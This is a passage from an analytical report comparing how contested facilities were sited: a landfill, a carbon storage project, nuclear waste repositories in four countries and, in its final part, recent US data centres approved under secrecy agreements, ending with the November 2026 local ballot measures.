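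Many specialists disagreed with the courts. The state geological survey's report was generally favourable, and a team from the federal EPA thought the site acceptable for PCBs and reported that water samples showed no change since it had opened. The court answered that two of the monitoring wells were 650 feet apart and that the company tested for only some chemicals. EPA also warned that digging up the drums could cause leaks, fires and explosions. The judges found this ironic, since the village had complained of the same dangers. The rulings establish that the smells, dust and spills were real and that the company's geological data were wrong. Large-scale contamination was a prediction, which the judges accepted as highly probable after hearing experts on both sides.

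Davis reported in *Judicial Rulings*, an August 1981 column in *Illinois Issues*, that removal of the waste was unlikely to begin until the company decided whether to appeal further. The legislature had meanwhile banned new hazardous waste sites above mines. In less populous counties, the same law barred new sites near a town without the town's approval. Wilsonville had no such power in 1976, and the law was not retroactive.

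### Barendrecht, the Netherlands

Two nearly empty gas fields lie largely under Barendrecht, a town of about 46,000 people near the port of Rotterdam. Shell planned to capture carbon dioxide from its refinery at nearby Pernis and store it in those fields. The company started preparing in 2006, and in 2007 the Dutch government announced a competition for subsidies to demonstrate carbon capture and storage (CCS).

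*Stakeholder participation practices and onshore CCS* (Brunsting, de Best-Waldhober and colleagues, 2010), from the Energy Research Centre of the Netherlands (ECN), gives the fullest account of what followed. It draws on project documents, local meetings the researchers attended, and interviews with nine representatives of the organisations involved. The nine included no one from the two ministries in charge and no residents without an official role. The paper's chronology, which stops in December 2009, lets readers compare the dates of the decisions with those of the meetings.

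| Date | Steps towards a decision | Contact with the town |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The government announces the subsidy; Shell gives notice that it will assess the project's environmental impact | Shell discusses its plans with the municipality |
| February 2008 | The province publishes Shell's notice | Shell holds its first public meeting; 60 people come, half of them professionals |
| April 2008 | The province and the economics ministry approve guidelines for the assessment | A second meeting draws about 250 people |
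| November–December 2008 | The government allocates €30 million to Shell, which submits its assessment and permit applications | The municipality completes a list of questions |
| January–February 2009 | The authorities accept the assessment as meeting the guidelines and allow six weeks for comments | Independent experts discuss the questions; over 1,100 people attend a municipal meeting |
| March 2009 | The national government takes control of permitting | An information centre opens in a shopping mall |
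| November 2009 | Ministers approve the project | |
| December 2009 | | Ministers explain their decision to 600 people in the local theatre |

Shell told the municipality about the project a year before it told the public, and most of the municipality was unenthusiastic from the start. Its main complaint was that it could not see why the country's first onshore storage project had to go under a densely populated town, and it argued that other locations should have been studied first. It also objected that the safety calculations came from models instead of experience, that house prices might fall, and that Shell would receive public money to deal with its own pollution.

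The public could formally take part in the Barendrecht project only by submitting views on the environmental assessment. The municipality had a few local permits to grant at the end of the process, but in March 2009 a change in the law allowed the economics ministry to overrule it on those. The government said the change would make procedures shorter and more effective, while the municipality saw it as a way to force the project through. In the summer of 2009 the government commissioned a report on alternative locations, along with two others on safety and on possible psychosomatic effects, but it had already allocated the subsidy to Barendrecht. The ministers approved the project once they had the results.

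Both sides exaggerated. A local politician said an accident could kill 100,000 people, and a minister told a newspaper that carbon dioxide was "completely harmless". Shell and the government said the technology was proven, but Shell acknowledged in its own assessment that there were still technical lessons to learn, mostly about joining the parts into one system. Nobody had yet run the whole chain onshore, from capture to injection into an empty gas field. People also reacted badly to Shell's remark that it would make no profit on the project, although Brunsting and colleagues thought this was true in the short term. They suggested that Shell could have admitted that the project was a strategic investment.

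Opponents organised petitions and a march, which drew around 900 signatures and 300 to 400 marchers, according to the leader of the local party behind them. In May 2009 the municipality formally rejected the project, saying some of its questions were still unanswered. At the ministers' meeting in December, the audience booed and whistled during the answers, and speaker after speaker called the process undemocratic.

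The government and Shell did consult Barendrecht. Officials from the province, the ministries and the municipality met every four to six weeks to discuss the procedure, and the government paid for experts chosen by the municipality. Shell published answers to the questions it had no time for at its second meeting. Brunsting and colleagues gave the participants credit for this, but found that the discussions were separate from the formal decision-making and gave the municipality no power over the permits or the policy. They recommended involving a municipality while the developer is preparing its assessment, so that the municipality can help decide what to study and who should do the research. Before anyone plans a particular project, they wrote, the government should lead a discussion of whether the country needs CCS at all.

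ECN's researchers called the usual practice "decide, announce, defend" and recommended "dialogue, design, implement" instead. In their approach, which resembles Colbourne's "engage-deliberate-decide", a project comes out of a discussion of the problem and the alternatives. They drew this advice from a failure and did not test it in the Barendrecht study.

ECN's *What happened in Barendrecht?!* (2010), a longer case study, covers the project up to June 2010, when the government had still not decided whether to carry it out. That November the new economics minister, Maxime Verhagen, cancelled it, mainly because of the three-year delay and "the total lack of support in the locality", he said (DutchNews, *Barendrecht CO2 storage plan halted*). About 7,600 homes stood above the storage site. Verhagen still considered carbon storage important for the climate and said projects under the North Sea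 and in the north of the country remained possible.

ECN also contributed the Barendrecht case to an international comparison of five storage projects, *Communication, project planning and management for carbon capture and storage projects*. A company had also picked the site at Carson, California, and that project was dropped too. ZeroGen in Australia, where the state government had backed a search for the best storage sites, was also dropped. The organisers of Otway, another Australian project, chose the site for its geology and sought the community's trust early, and the project completed its first phase of injection. *Analysis of a prominent carbon storage project failure*, by van Egmond and Hekkert, emphasises the Dutch government's changing view of the Barendrecht project.

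### Common features and differences

All four developers had chosen a site before the wider public could formally comment, and all four could point to rules they had followed. In each case, the official procedure also addressed a narrower question than the one people were angry about. Searsport's opponents worried about nuclear safety and cost, but the decisive proceeding concerned the definition of a fault. At Seabrook, the parties spent years on the temperature of the cooling water and where it would go. Barendrecht's residents could comment on an assessment of storage under their town, but many wanted to know why it had to be under a town.

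Some developers were much more honest and open than others. Central Maine Power denied a preference that it plainly had, and Earthline left a village believing that it would receive harmless residues. Public Service, by contrast, made no secret of its site, and the town itself approved the sale of the land. In Barendrecht, Shell and the authorities put reports and minutes online, though much of it was hard for a layperson to follow. Despite this openness, the Public Service and Barendrecht projects both faced long fights.

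The host community did not always lead the opposition. Searsport's officials wanted the plant throughout, and the plant's opponents came from the surrounding towns. Seabrook at first favoured its plant but turned against it during construction. Wilsonville turned against its project within days of a newspaper report. Barendrecht's municipality had doubts from its first conversations with Shell.

The opponents' power to stop a project also varied. The villagers of Wilsonville had no formal say over the permits, but they won an order to close a working landfill. Seabrook's opponents had years of hearings and appeals but lost nearly all of them, and the plant is the only one of the four facilities that went into lasting operation. At Searsport, state officials rejected the last of the three projects because of forecasts of electricity demand, so the town might have ended up without a plant even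 if nobody had objected. Barendrecht is the only case in which the government gave local opposition as a reason for cancelling.

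## What happened when governments picked nuclear waste sites first?

When the Dutch government cancelled the Barendrecht project, the country went without it. Governments cannot do that with radioactive waste, which already exists and has to go somewhere. Most countries that have studied the problem prefer to put the more dangerous kinds in a repository, a deep underground facility for permanent disposal.

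A repository burdens its neighbours for much longer than a power station. Spent fuel, the used fuel from reactors, stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years, so most of the people at risk have not been born and cannot be consulted. Britain's planned repository was for less radioactive waste, but its designers still had to show that the yearly risk of death or hereditary defect to any member of the public would stay below one in a million, possibly for millions of years, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Radioactive Waste* (1997). That limit is about a hundredth of the average risk from natural background radiation. Nobody can check such a prediction by waiting, so residents have to trust whoever makes it.

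A country needs only one or two repositories, so one or two districts have to take everyone else's waste. In 2011 the United States kept nearly 65,000 metric tons of commercial spent fuel at 75 sites in 33 states, according to GAO's *Commercial Nuclear Waste* (2011). Politicians from those places had a reason to vote for a repository somewhere else. National governments can usually override a local refusal by passing a law or deciding a planning appeal themselves, so they are tempted to settle the site first and deal with objections later.

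Research can lock a government into a site. Geologists cannot tell from maps whether rock will hold waste long enough, so a government may spend billions on boreholes and tunnels before it knows whether a site is suitable. Each borehole adds to that site's advantage over places nobody has studied. Because the waste can stay in pools and casks at the reactors, a government that meets fierce opposition can put off the problem for decades.

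### Yucca Mountain, Nevada

Local and state opposition defeated federal plans for repositories in Kansas and New Mexico in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 set up a more methodical search. The Department of Energy (DOE) studied nine sites, six in the West and three in the South. In 1986 it recommended three for detailed investigation: Hanford in Washington State, Deaf Smith County in Texas, and Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. It also postponed the search for a second repository indefinitely, according to a timeline by the University of Nevada, Reno.

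Nevada did not want to be considered for the nuclear waste site. Richard Bryan, its attorney general and later its governor, fought the proposal for years, according to Reno News & Review's *Screw Nevada* (2011). A scientific comparison of sites might still have sent the waste elsewhere, but in 1987 Bryan learned that a senator from Louisiana was planning to end the comparison and make Nevada the only candidate.

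In the early morning of 22 December 1987, Congress passed a major spending bill that made Yucca Mountain, Nevada, the only candidate site, and President Reagan signed it that day. Under the U.S. Code's *Redirection of Nuclear Waste Program*, the Department of Energy had 90 days to stop all work at the other candidate sites, except for restoring the land. Nevadans call the law the "Screw Nevada" bill. Richard Bryan, Nevada's governor at the time, described it as "raw, naked politics" in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Twenty-five years later, 'Screw Nevada' bill elicits strong feelings* (2012).

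Congress had not yet formally decided to build anything at Yucca Mountain. DOE still had to find out whether the site was suitable. If it was not, DOE had to go back to Congress for instructions (The Texas Observer, 1988). But nobody was studying any other site, so rejecting Yucca Mountain would have meant starting again. Congress had fixed the outcome by narrowing the list, much as Dutch planners did with their freight railway.

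Dina Titus, a Nevada congresswoman who had opposed the project for more than 30 years, thought this changed the research as well. She told the Las Vegas Sun (2017) that officials had once asked whether the site was suitable but were now "looking to see how they can make it suitable". Scientific scrutiny did continue after 1987, however. Jerry Szymanski, a DOE scientist, argued that mineral deposits around the mountain came from water welling up from below, and that this should have disqualified the site. The National Research Council studied the question at length and rejected his argument in 1992.

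Nevada's formal chance to object came more than 14 years after the amendment. In 2002 DOE recommended the site to President George W. Bush, who recommended it to Congress. The 1982 law then let the state veto the choice, but simple majorities in both houses could override the veto. Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed the site in April, and Congress completed the override in July. The veto had little chance of surviving because Congress had picked the site itself and most of its members represented states with waste they wanted to send elsewhere.

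DOE applied for a construction licence in June 2008. Nine months later, the energy secretary in the new Obama administration announced plans to end the project. In March 2010 DOE asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing board to let it withdraw the application permanently. Its reason, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (2011), was that the people of Nevada did not accept the repository. DOE cited no technical or safety problem. The board refused because the law obliged DOE to continue. But DOE was already dismantling the programme, and the funding ended in 2011.

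By then DOE had spent nearly $15 billion since 1983 evaluating possible sites, mostly Yucca Mountain, according to a GAO figure reported by the Nuclear Energy Institute (2011), the industry's trade association. The delay may cost far more. DOE had contracted to start taking spent fuel from the utilities in January 1998, and the utilities have successfully sued it for the cost of storing the fuel since then. GAO put the government's liability at more than $15.4 billion in 2011, and Representative Mike Levin put it at $56.5 billion for 2025.

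The 1987 decision did not cause all of this loss. GAO blamed the missed 1998 deadline on both technical complexities and opposition, and a fair comparison of three sites might also have run late. Still, after reviewing earlier reports and interviewing officials and national organisations, GAO concluded that social and political opposition, not technical issues, was the key obstacle to a repository. DOE strongly disagreed with a draft of GAO's report.

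The 1987 choice of Yucca Mountain still stands in law. Marla Morales, a DOE official, told the trade publication Utility Dive in 2026 that the site is "still the codified repository". But the energy secretary has made clear that he does not see it as the solution, and DOE is asking states to volunteer instead.

### Sellafield, England

Unlike the list that Congress cut in public, Britain's list of sites was secret. The nuclear industry set up a company called Nirex in 1982 to dispose of its waste, but public opposition soon forced Nirex to give up on shallow burial. In 1987 the government agreed that Nirex should look for one deep site for low- and intermediate-level waste, which gives off less heat than spent fuel.

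Nirex had a shortlist of 12 sites by the late 1980s, but it admitted to considering only Sellafield in Cumbria and Dounreay on the north coast of Scotland, which both already had nuclear works. The full list came out in June 2005 under the Freedom of Information Act. Morris (2005) reported in *Revealed* that it included two islands in the Outer Hebrides and two places in Essex. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, Nirex kept the list secret to avoid "blighting" the areas on it.

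Potentially suitable rock lies under almost half the country, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, so geology did not force Nirex to choose Sellafield. But public opposition had defeated every attempt to investigate a site outside the two nuclear areas. Even at Sellafield, Cumbria County Council refused permission for an exploratory borehole, and the government overruled it in March 1989, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. In 1991 Nirex announced that it had narrowed its search to Sellafield, because most of the waste was already there and would not have to be transported.

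The public did not learn how Sellafield had got onto the shortlist until a planning inquiry in 1995–96. C. V. Knipe, a geologist and engineer who advised the inspector, reconstructed Nirex's search in the *Assessor's Report* (1996).

| Sites left | Main grounds for the cut |
|---|---|
| Nearly 500 | None: the starting list |
| About 200 | Preliminary geology, environment and planning |
| About 160 | Land ownership |
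| About 120 | Size of the available land |
| 39 | Geology alone |
| 19 | Availability, safety, geology, transport and other factors |
| 12 | All factors |

Nirex added its eventual choice, Sellafield B, after the list had been cut to 39 sites, so it missed the only round based on geology alone. Knipe would have expected it to drop out fairly early if it had been on the original list. A good site has slow-moving groundwater and simple, predictable rock. At Sellafield the groundwater travels only 6 or 7 kilometres from the hills to the sea and falls more than 100 metres on the way. The repository would have been in complicated volcanic rock.

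Nirex had a team score the shortlisted sites on 30 attributes, including cost, safety and environmental effects. Sellafield B came first overall, but it scored only 34 out of 100 for geological predictability. A second site at Sellafield scored zero, and every other site scored at least 63. When the team made pessimistic assumptions about what it did not know, Sellafield B fell to fifth.

Knipe thought the team's geological attributes and their relative weights were reasonable, and did not accuse the team of rigging the scores. The team had recommended investigating at least three sites, because only fieldwork could settle the uncertainties. Nirex investigated two and then dropped one.

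Other documents support Knipe's account. Smythe, a geologist and critic of plans to bury waste in West Cumbria, used freedom-of-information requests to reconstruct the original list. It had 537 sites but did not include Longlands Farm, where Nirex later wanted to dig.

Nirex planned an underground laboratory at the farm to study the rock, with two shafts up to 1,020 metres deep. It would hold no radioactive waste. The county council refused permission, partly because of the risk of lock-in. It argued that the spending and the damage to the area would amount to a "halfway" commitment to a repository, so it had to ask at that stage why Nirex had picked Sellafield. The council's reasons appear in the inspector's report, McDonald's *Cumbria County Council Appeal by United Kingdom Nirex Limited*.

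Nirex appealed, and the inquiry sat for 66 days between September 1995 and February 1996. The government had announced that the inquiry was not the place to reopen national policy on deep disposal, and promised another full inquiry before anyone built a repository. Nirex believed it had government support to evaluate Sellafield alone, but McDonald thought the company had to justify its choice against alternatives.

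McDonald found that Nirex did not understand groundwater movement well enough and called the application "seriously premature". Digging the shafts too soon could also have spoiled other measurements. The environment secretary, John Gummer, refused permission in March 1997.

The inquiry took place years after Nirex had settled on Sellafield, but it still mattered because the minister could say no. It could not, however, find a better site. Nirex was not investigating any other site, so the minister's refusal stopped the whole search. Investment since 1976 was nearly £500 million, and the country had little to show for it.

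The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology doubted that better timing would have been enough. It asked when the right time to apply would have been, if this application was premature, given that Nirex needed the laboratory to collect the missing data. It also thought that lawyers and experts at an adversarial inquiry could argue almost indefinitely about uncertainties that nobody could resolve.

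The inspector was more direct in a later letter to *The Guardian*. In *Flaws in search for nuclear waste site*, McDonald (2007) wrote that a strong desire to build close to Sellafield had "irrationally affected" the selection. *Concepts That Could Aid a Site Selection Process*, a Nirex paper by Atherton, Hooper and Mathieson (2004), acknowledged that inadequate public involvement had contributed to the failure. It also described a view that Cumbria was tacitly expected to take the repository in return for the continued prosperity of its nuclear industry.

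Britain now asks communities to volunteer. After Lincolnshire withdrew in June 2025, the two remaining areas were both in Cumbria, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.K. community withdraws from disposal facility siting process* (2025).

### Gorleben, Germany

The West German state of Lower Saxony chose Gorleben in about six months. In August 1976 Premier Ernst Albrecht's government set up a working group of officials from four ministries and the state chancellery, according to the chair of a later inquiry by the Bundestag, the German parliament. On 22 February 1977 the state named Gorleben, a village above a large salt dome near the East German border, as the site for a nuclear disposal centre. The plans included a plant for reprocessing spent fuel and a repository in the salt. The federal government accepted the site on 5 July 1977 and decided to look into alternatives as a precaution.

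The federal government ran a "citizens' dialogue" on nuclear power from 1974 to 1983, which Meyer and Oertel (2024) study in *Bürgerdialog Kernenergie (1974-1983)*. In spring 1979 Lower Saxony also held a hearing at which supporters and critics of the Gorleben centre debated the plans in front of Albrecht. He then declared, amid large protests, that the reprocessing plant was politically impossible. Opposition after the announcement therefore removed a major part of the project, but exploration of the salt dome went ahead.

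Gorleben became the preferred site in 1977, and in 1983 Helmut Kohl's new federal government decided to explore it and none of the alternatives. In 1996 Angela Merkel, then environment minister, decided to continue. The Green party criticised her decision in *Alternativlos Gorleben* (2012), arguing that there were doubts about the site and that the government did not hold all the rights to the salt. Residents and opponents of nuclear power from elsewhere demonstrated and blocked waste shipments there for almost four decades.

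Germans still disagree about how bad the original decision was. A commission that the Bundestag set up to prepare a new search found serious defects in it, writing that by today's standards it lacked transparency and clear, justified and accepted criteria. The Greens went further in *Druck und Willkür* ("Pressure and Arbitrariness", 2011), calling the 1977 choice arbitrary and accusing the Kohl government of manipulating the scientific case in 1983. The party had long opposed nuclear power, and the report is its own account of a parliamentary inquiry in which it took part.

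The historian Tiggemann reached the opposite conclusion. His study of about 100 pages found the selection of Gorleben legitimate, appropriate and usual. The environmental group Greenpeace attacked the study in *Studie zu Endlagerstandort Gorleben einseitig beschönigend und manipulativ* (2010). It conceded that Tiggemann had left out no facts, but complained that he had played down the criticisms or put them in his 500 footnotes. The commission could not settle the argument either, and printed two versions of Gorleben's history side by side, one from its own working group and one from a Christian Democrat member, Steffen Kanitz, according to its papers in the Bundestag archive.

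These judgements may conflict less than they seem to. If governments in the 1970s usually chose nuclear sites in private and without published criteria, the choice of Gorleben could have been normal for its time and still have had every defect the commission found.

In 2013 Germany passed a law that restarted the search across the whole country and required criteria to be settled before sites were compared. In September 2020, in the first nationwide comparison under those criteria, the federal company responsible for disposal excluded Gorleben, the only site Germany had explored for its most radioactive waste. The company's reasons were geological and included weaknesses in the layers above the salt. The exclusion came 43 years after Albrecht's announcement, and by then the exploration had cost well over €1.5 billion. It doesn't prove that anyone in 1977 knew the dome was unsuitable, because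 the criteria came later.

### Buan, South Korea

South Korea's government began looking for a repository site in 1986 and failed repeatedly, according to Huh's doctoral dissertation, *Justice, Democracy and the Siting of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (2013). In December 1994, for example, it announced that Gulupdo, an island near Incheon, was the best of ten possible sites. It gave up the plan a year later, citing earthquake faults, though Huh thinks local opposition was the main reason. In 2000 the government invited 46 coastal cities to apply, and none did.

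In February 2003 the government combined the two methods. Local governments could volunteer, but if none did by the deadline, it would pick one of four places it had already investigated. It also warned that it would not tolerate protests against the final decision. The host would receive 300 billion won for local development, six times the earlier amount, and the government later added a particle accelerator to the offer.

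The people of Wido, an island of 1,468 inhabitants about 14 kilometres off the coast, were interested. Their catches were falling, and officials had unofficially suggested paying each household 500 million won. Wido belongs to Buan county, whose head, Kim Jong-kyu, announced on 11 July that the county would apply. An hour later the county's elected assembly voted against applying. Kim applied anyway on 14 July, with the signatures of 80 per cent of Wido's residents. The government accepted at once, and President Roh Moo-hyun telephoned to praise Kim's bravery, according to the South China Morning Post's *Waste land*. On 24 July the ministry in charge confirmed Wido as the site.

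Buan had formally volunteered, but one official had committed the county against its assembly's vote, and only the islanders had agreed. They expected large payments, while the county's mainland residents would share the risk and get much less. O'Hare and colleagues had found a similar split between host communities and neighbouring towns.

The terms soon got worse. On 27 July the minister promised the islanders between 300 and 500 million won in cash, according to Nuclear Engineering International. NS Energy reported that the president's office withdrew the offer two days later, saying it would set an undesirable precedent. The government also announced that it would store spent fuel on Wido temporarily, although even supporters had expected the island to take only waste that was less radioactive. The government's experts reported solid rock and no active fault, but a Korean research institute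 had judged the island unsuitable in 1991.

The day after the ministry confirmed the site, 12,000 people demonstrated in Buan. Residents held candlelit protests every night until the following February, usually with 1,000 to 3,000 people. Parents kept their children out of school for about 40 days. In September attackers seriously injured Kim at a public meeting, and the government increased the number of riot police from 2,000 to 8,000. By the end of the conflict, about 500 residents and 200 police officers had been hurt.

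Serious talks began only in October, three months after the decision. Both sides agreed to hold a local referendum, but residents wanted it as soon as possible and the government wanted to wait until after the next year's general election. Residents suspected that the government was stalling. Huh thinks that officials were already fairly sure they would lose, and a leading newspaper predicted that 88.3 per cent of residents would vote no. In December the government announced that it would hold a referendum, and the minister responsible resigned the next day. The government was still reluctant to set a date.

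In early 2004 the residents held their own vote. Turnout was 72 per cent, and 92 per cent of voters rejected the repository. The government replied that the result had no legal force. Opponents had run the vote, and some supporters may have stayed at home, but about 66 per cent of all eligible voters had voted no, so the repository would have lost even if every abstainer had supported it. The government later withdrew the plan, and Huh believes the vote contributed to this.

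In Buan, 8,000 police failed to stop the protests. Even so, a county official and a local representative who had worked to attract the repository told Huh that the project would have succeeded if the government had used more force against the opposition.

After Buan, the government ruled out spent fuel at the new site and offered more money, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *South Korean nuclear waste dump vote*. It also let four local governments compete by referendum. Gyeongju won in November 2005, 19 years after the search began. In Buan, fishing, tourism and local businesses had lost a great deal of income. Supporters and opponents of the repository remained so hostile that the county could not hold its annual festival.

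## Are data centres being sited the same way?

A data centre is a building full of servers for AI and other online services. Unlike a nuclear waste repository, which needs the right rock, it mainly needs land, a fast network connection and a lot of electricity, so its developer can consider sites in several states at once. Drapeau (2026), in *The data-center backlash has broken into the midterms*, put the number operating in the United States at 4,000 or more, with about 3,000 more planned or under construction.

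Many data centre projects start as Searsport's nuclear plant did, with a company choosing a site in private. But elected officials now often know about the project and have signed agreements not to discuss it, and public debate before approval can last weeks instead of years.

### Nondisclosure agreements

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract to keep information secret. Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) reports that at least 50 public officials in Louisiana have signed NDAs with the state's development agency since early 2024. No elected official had signed one with the agency in the previous governor's last four years. Some of the NDAs concerned projects other than data centres, including a steel mill and a golf tournament.

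The agency's standard non-disclosure agreement covers technical, financial and business information about a prospective company, and forbids the official who signs it to disclose anything about the project, including the company's name. Each project gets a code name, such as "Project Gondor". Large companies often add their own agreements, and Meta required one from everybody who took part in talks about its Hyperion data centre. Some legislators have signed general agreements covering any project the agency discusses with them, although many of them sit on committees that consider laws that could benefit those projects.

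Susan Bourgeois, who heads the agency, said officials can "uncloak" the information "when the time is appropriate". In Shreveport, they did so on the day the project was announced. Abigail Whittington, a resident, heard a rumour about a data centre in November 2025 and asked her mayor and state legislators about it. They had all signed NDAs, and none gave her an answer. On 23 February 2026 the governor announced that Amazon would build a $12 billion data centre in the area. A state representative from the same parish (county), who had not signed an NDA, had not known about the project beforehand.

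Sometimes a company's identity stays secret even after its project is announced. Officials in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, worked with two shell companies on a $1 billion data centre, according to PBS Wisconsin's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals*. A news report identified Meta as the likely company in April 2025, but Meta did not confirm it for another eight months. When Meta wrote on Facebook that it was honoured to have joined the community, a resident replied, "We would have been honored to have the opportunity to decline". In WPR's *4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals*, a local official defended the city, saying that the governor and others had identified the site for a major development as early as 2019, and that for months after the non-disclosure agreement nobody knew whether the data centre would go ahead.

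Nobody has a reliable national count of these agreements. In Virginia, the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found them in at least 25 of the 31 data centre projects they surveyed in 2025. In Minnesota, eight cities and two counties have signed them. Government Technology reported that North Mankato agreed to sign one five minutes after the developer's email.

### Boyce, Louisiana

Boyce is a town of about 1,000 people in Rapides Parish, Louisiana. Applied Digital, a Dallas company that develops data centres and leases them to technology firms, is building a $3.6 billion campus on farmland nearby. Its first phase will draw 300 megawatts, enough for roughly 200,000 homes. Hawkins's *In Louisiana, NDAs covered up a data center deal* (2026), an NPR report, reconstructs the negotiations from public records. The longer written version, Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials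 are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), reports that at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the local development board that negotiated the deal signed non-disclosure agreements.

The timeline below also uses two earlier local news reports on the building site: the Natchitoches Parish Journal's *Construction at Boyce data center site visible from I-49* (2026) and the Rapides Parish Journal's *Construction at Boyce data center site along I-49* (2026).

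| Date | What the company and officials did | What residents could learn |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Applied Digital and members of the state development agency sign NDAs | |
| Late 2025 | Applied Digital buys 672 acres for $26.9 million | Rumours spread; people who ask get silence or hear that the details are confidential |
| January 2026 | Members of the local development board sign NDAs | |
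| February 2026 | The board approves a special district covering the site | |
| March 2026 | The company levels the ground | Drivers can see a large construction tent; local news sites name the developer |
| 23 April 2026 | The board approves the deal | The vote takes place at a public meeting, with little discussion |
| May 2026 | | The state announces the project |
| June 2026 | | Residents question the board and the company at a town hall |

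The first officials therefore knew of the project about 16 months before the vote. Residents could have learned from the local news in late March who owned the site and roughly what it was for. That left four weeks before the board voted, and by then the company was already preparing the ground.

The land cost less than one per cent of the project's price, so buying it did not by itself tie Applied Digital to Boyce. The electricity supply probably mattered more. *Louisiana's data center boom reaches new heights* (Rapides Parish Journal, 2026) reported at the end of March that the power arrangements were largely worked out. *A Question of Fit* (Kassir, 2026), a report from the California Institute of Technology, points out that a developer that starts again elsewhere may wait years for a grid connection. Formally, the board could still have voted no in April, but its members had spent the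 winter negotiating the deal.

At the town hall, officials and company representatives cited an outside study that found the environmental impact would be negligible. The crowd booed when they admitted they would not publish it. Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy who streamed the meeting online, accepts that the country needs data centres and hopes this one brings jobs, but he complained that "the information should have been available before decisions were made, not after".

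### The case for secrecy

Earlier developers hid their plans mainly from landowners who might raise the price. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, told NPR that his main reason for using non-disclosure agreements is securities law. News of a new campus could move the company's share price, so an official who knows about it early could break insider-trading rules without realising. Cummins would like to do without the agreements, because secrecy "just feels sneaky to people".

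Bourgeois argued that a company looking at several states does not want each to know what the others are offering, or its competitors to know which region it is considering. She also argued that non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) let the state involve more officials sooner, because it worries less about a leak that could lose it the deal. Applied Digital told MPR News (2025) that NDAs stop mayors from giving away industry secrets if a deal falls through.

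Most of these reasons for secrecy apply only for a time. Once the company owns the land, it no longer has to worry about the price rising, and once the state has announced the campus, nobody can trade on inside knowledge of it. Neither reason explains why the environmental study at Boyce stayed private in June. If the study contained trade secrets, the company could have removed them and published the rest.

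Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, a critic of the nondisclosure agreements, argued that secrecy justified by competition also hurts towns, because they cannot bargain for a better deal if they don't know what the company has offered elsewhere. He traced the practice to Amazon's 2018 contest for a second headquarters, in which every competing city and state had to sign an agreement.

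Cummins said his company generally lets local officials decide how to involve the public. But Ralph Hennessy, the director of the board at Boyce, said Applied Digital had required the NDAs, under which those officials had promised not to inform residents.

### How closely the three stages fit

Applied Digital moved faster at Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. The mayors of Harwood and neighbouring Fargo signed NDAs in July 2025 (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'*). The company announced the $3 billion project on 18 August and held the first meeting a week later (Dubensky, 2025, *Data Center Proposed for Harwood Prompts Anger*). The city council approved the rezoning on 10 September, 23 days after the announcement. Route Fifty's *Data center dilemma* (2026) reports that when the public first heard of the project, permitting was already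 under way and the groundbreaking was weeks away.

The council could legally have refused the project, but Fargo was trying to annex the site. Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, feared that the company would then build there anyway and pay its taxes to Fargo, leaving Harwood with "all the headaches and none of the benefit". Fargo would have needed a judge's order, so annexation wasn't certain, but the risk gave the council a reason to approve the project even if every resident at the meeting opposed it.

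Both Applied Digital projects fit the first two stages of decide-announce-defend well. The main difference from Searsport is that, in the first stage, state and local officials knew about the plans and kept them secret, whereas Maine's state officials had not known about the Searsport plans.

The third stage fits data centres less well. Seabrook's opponents had years of hearings and appeals, while Harwood's had about three weeks before the council's vote. Louisiana still requires public comment on environmental permits for major facilities, and an elected commission must approve the power agreements. But in December 2025 the commission adopted a faster timetable for approving power plants tied to projects such as data centres. Residents who have little chance to delay a project during permitting may turn to elections.

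Nick Phillips, an Applied Digital executive, told Rogelberg that the company offers town halls, public forums and one-to-one meetings well beyond what the law requires, so that people can learn about its projects "before they are built". This may well be true, but a company can hold these meetings after it has chosen the site.

### Late notice, and what communities have done about it

Kassir found that communities have objected both to the burdens of data centres and to learning about critical decisions when projects were already well under way. The report grew out of presentations at a Caltech workshop in June 2026, so this is an informed judgement, not a survey result. It lists three responses: moratoria, which give a community time to decide what it wants; transparency rules, which prevent a project from advancing without public scrutiny; and engagement requirements, which give residents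 formal opportunities to speak.

Kassir argued that a community loses most of its bargaining power once a project has its approvals and the utility has agreed to supply it. Before that, a town or utility that can offer a quick grid connection may be able to ask for a lot in return, such as batteries that also support the public grid. Residents' knowledge is also more useful before the design is fixed, because a cooling system that saves water may use more electricity, and the better choice depends on which is scarcer locally.

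In many places, though, old industrial zoning already permits data centres, and the local government may have little power to refuse one or attach conditions. An engagement requirement there could produce a well-run consultation that has little effect on the outcome. Kassir therefore advised towns to revise their zoning before a developer arrives. Bourgeois, defending NDAs, similarly said that communities that don't want data centres should put policies in place beforehand. Critics replied that a town can't be expected to legislate against every new industry in advance.

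Some governments have acted against the secrecy. In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, barred the state agencies he oversees from using NDAs on data centre projects. Shapiro also required local approval and enforceable commitments on power and water, according to Drapeau. Legislators in several other states, including Michigan and Ohio, have introduced bills against such NDAs.

### The November 2026 votes

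Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. Redbud Consulting counted 45 measures, of which the industry also won only one.

*North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) gives a breakdown of the measures by the election reference site Ballotpedia, which includes five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoria in Maine and two statements of opposition in Illinois. Others set zoning requirements or required a public vote on large projects. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four places there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, a twelfth of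 what the first phase at Boyce will draw. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, voters approved an outright ban and removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

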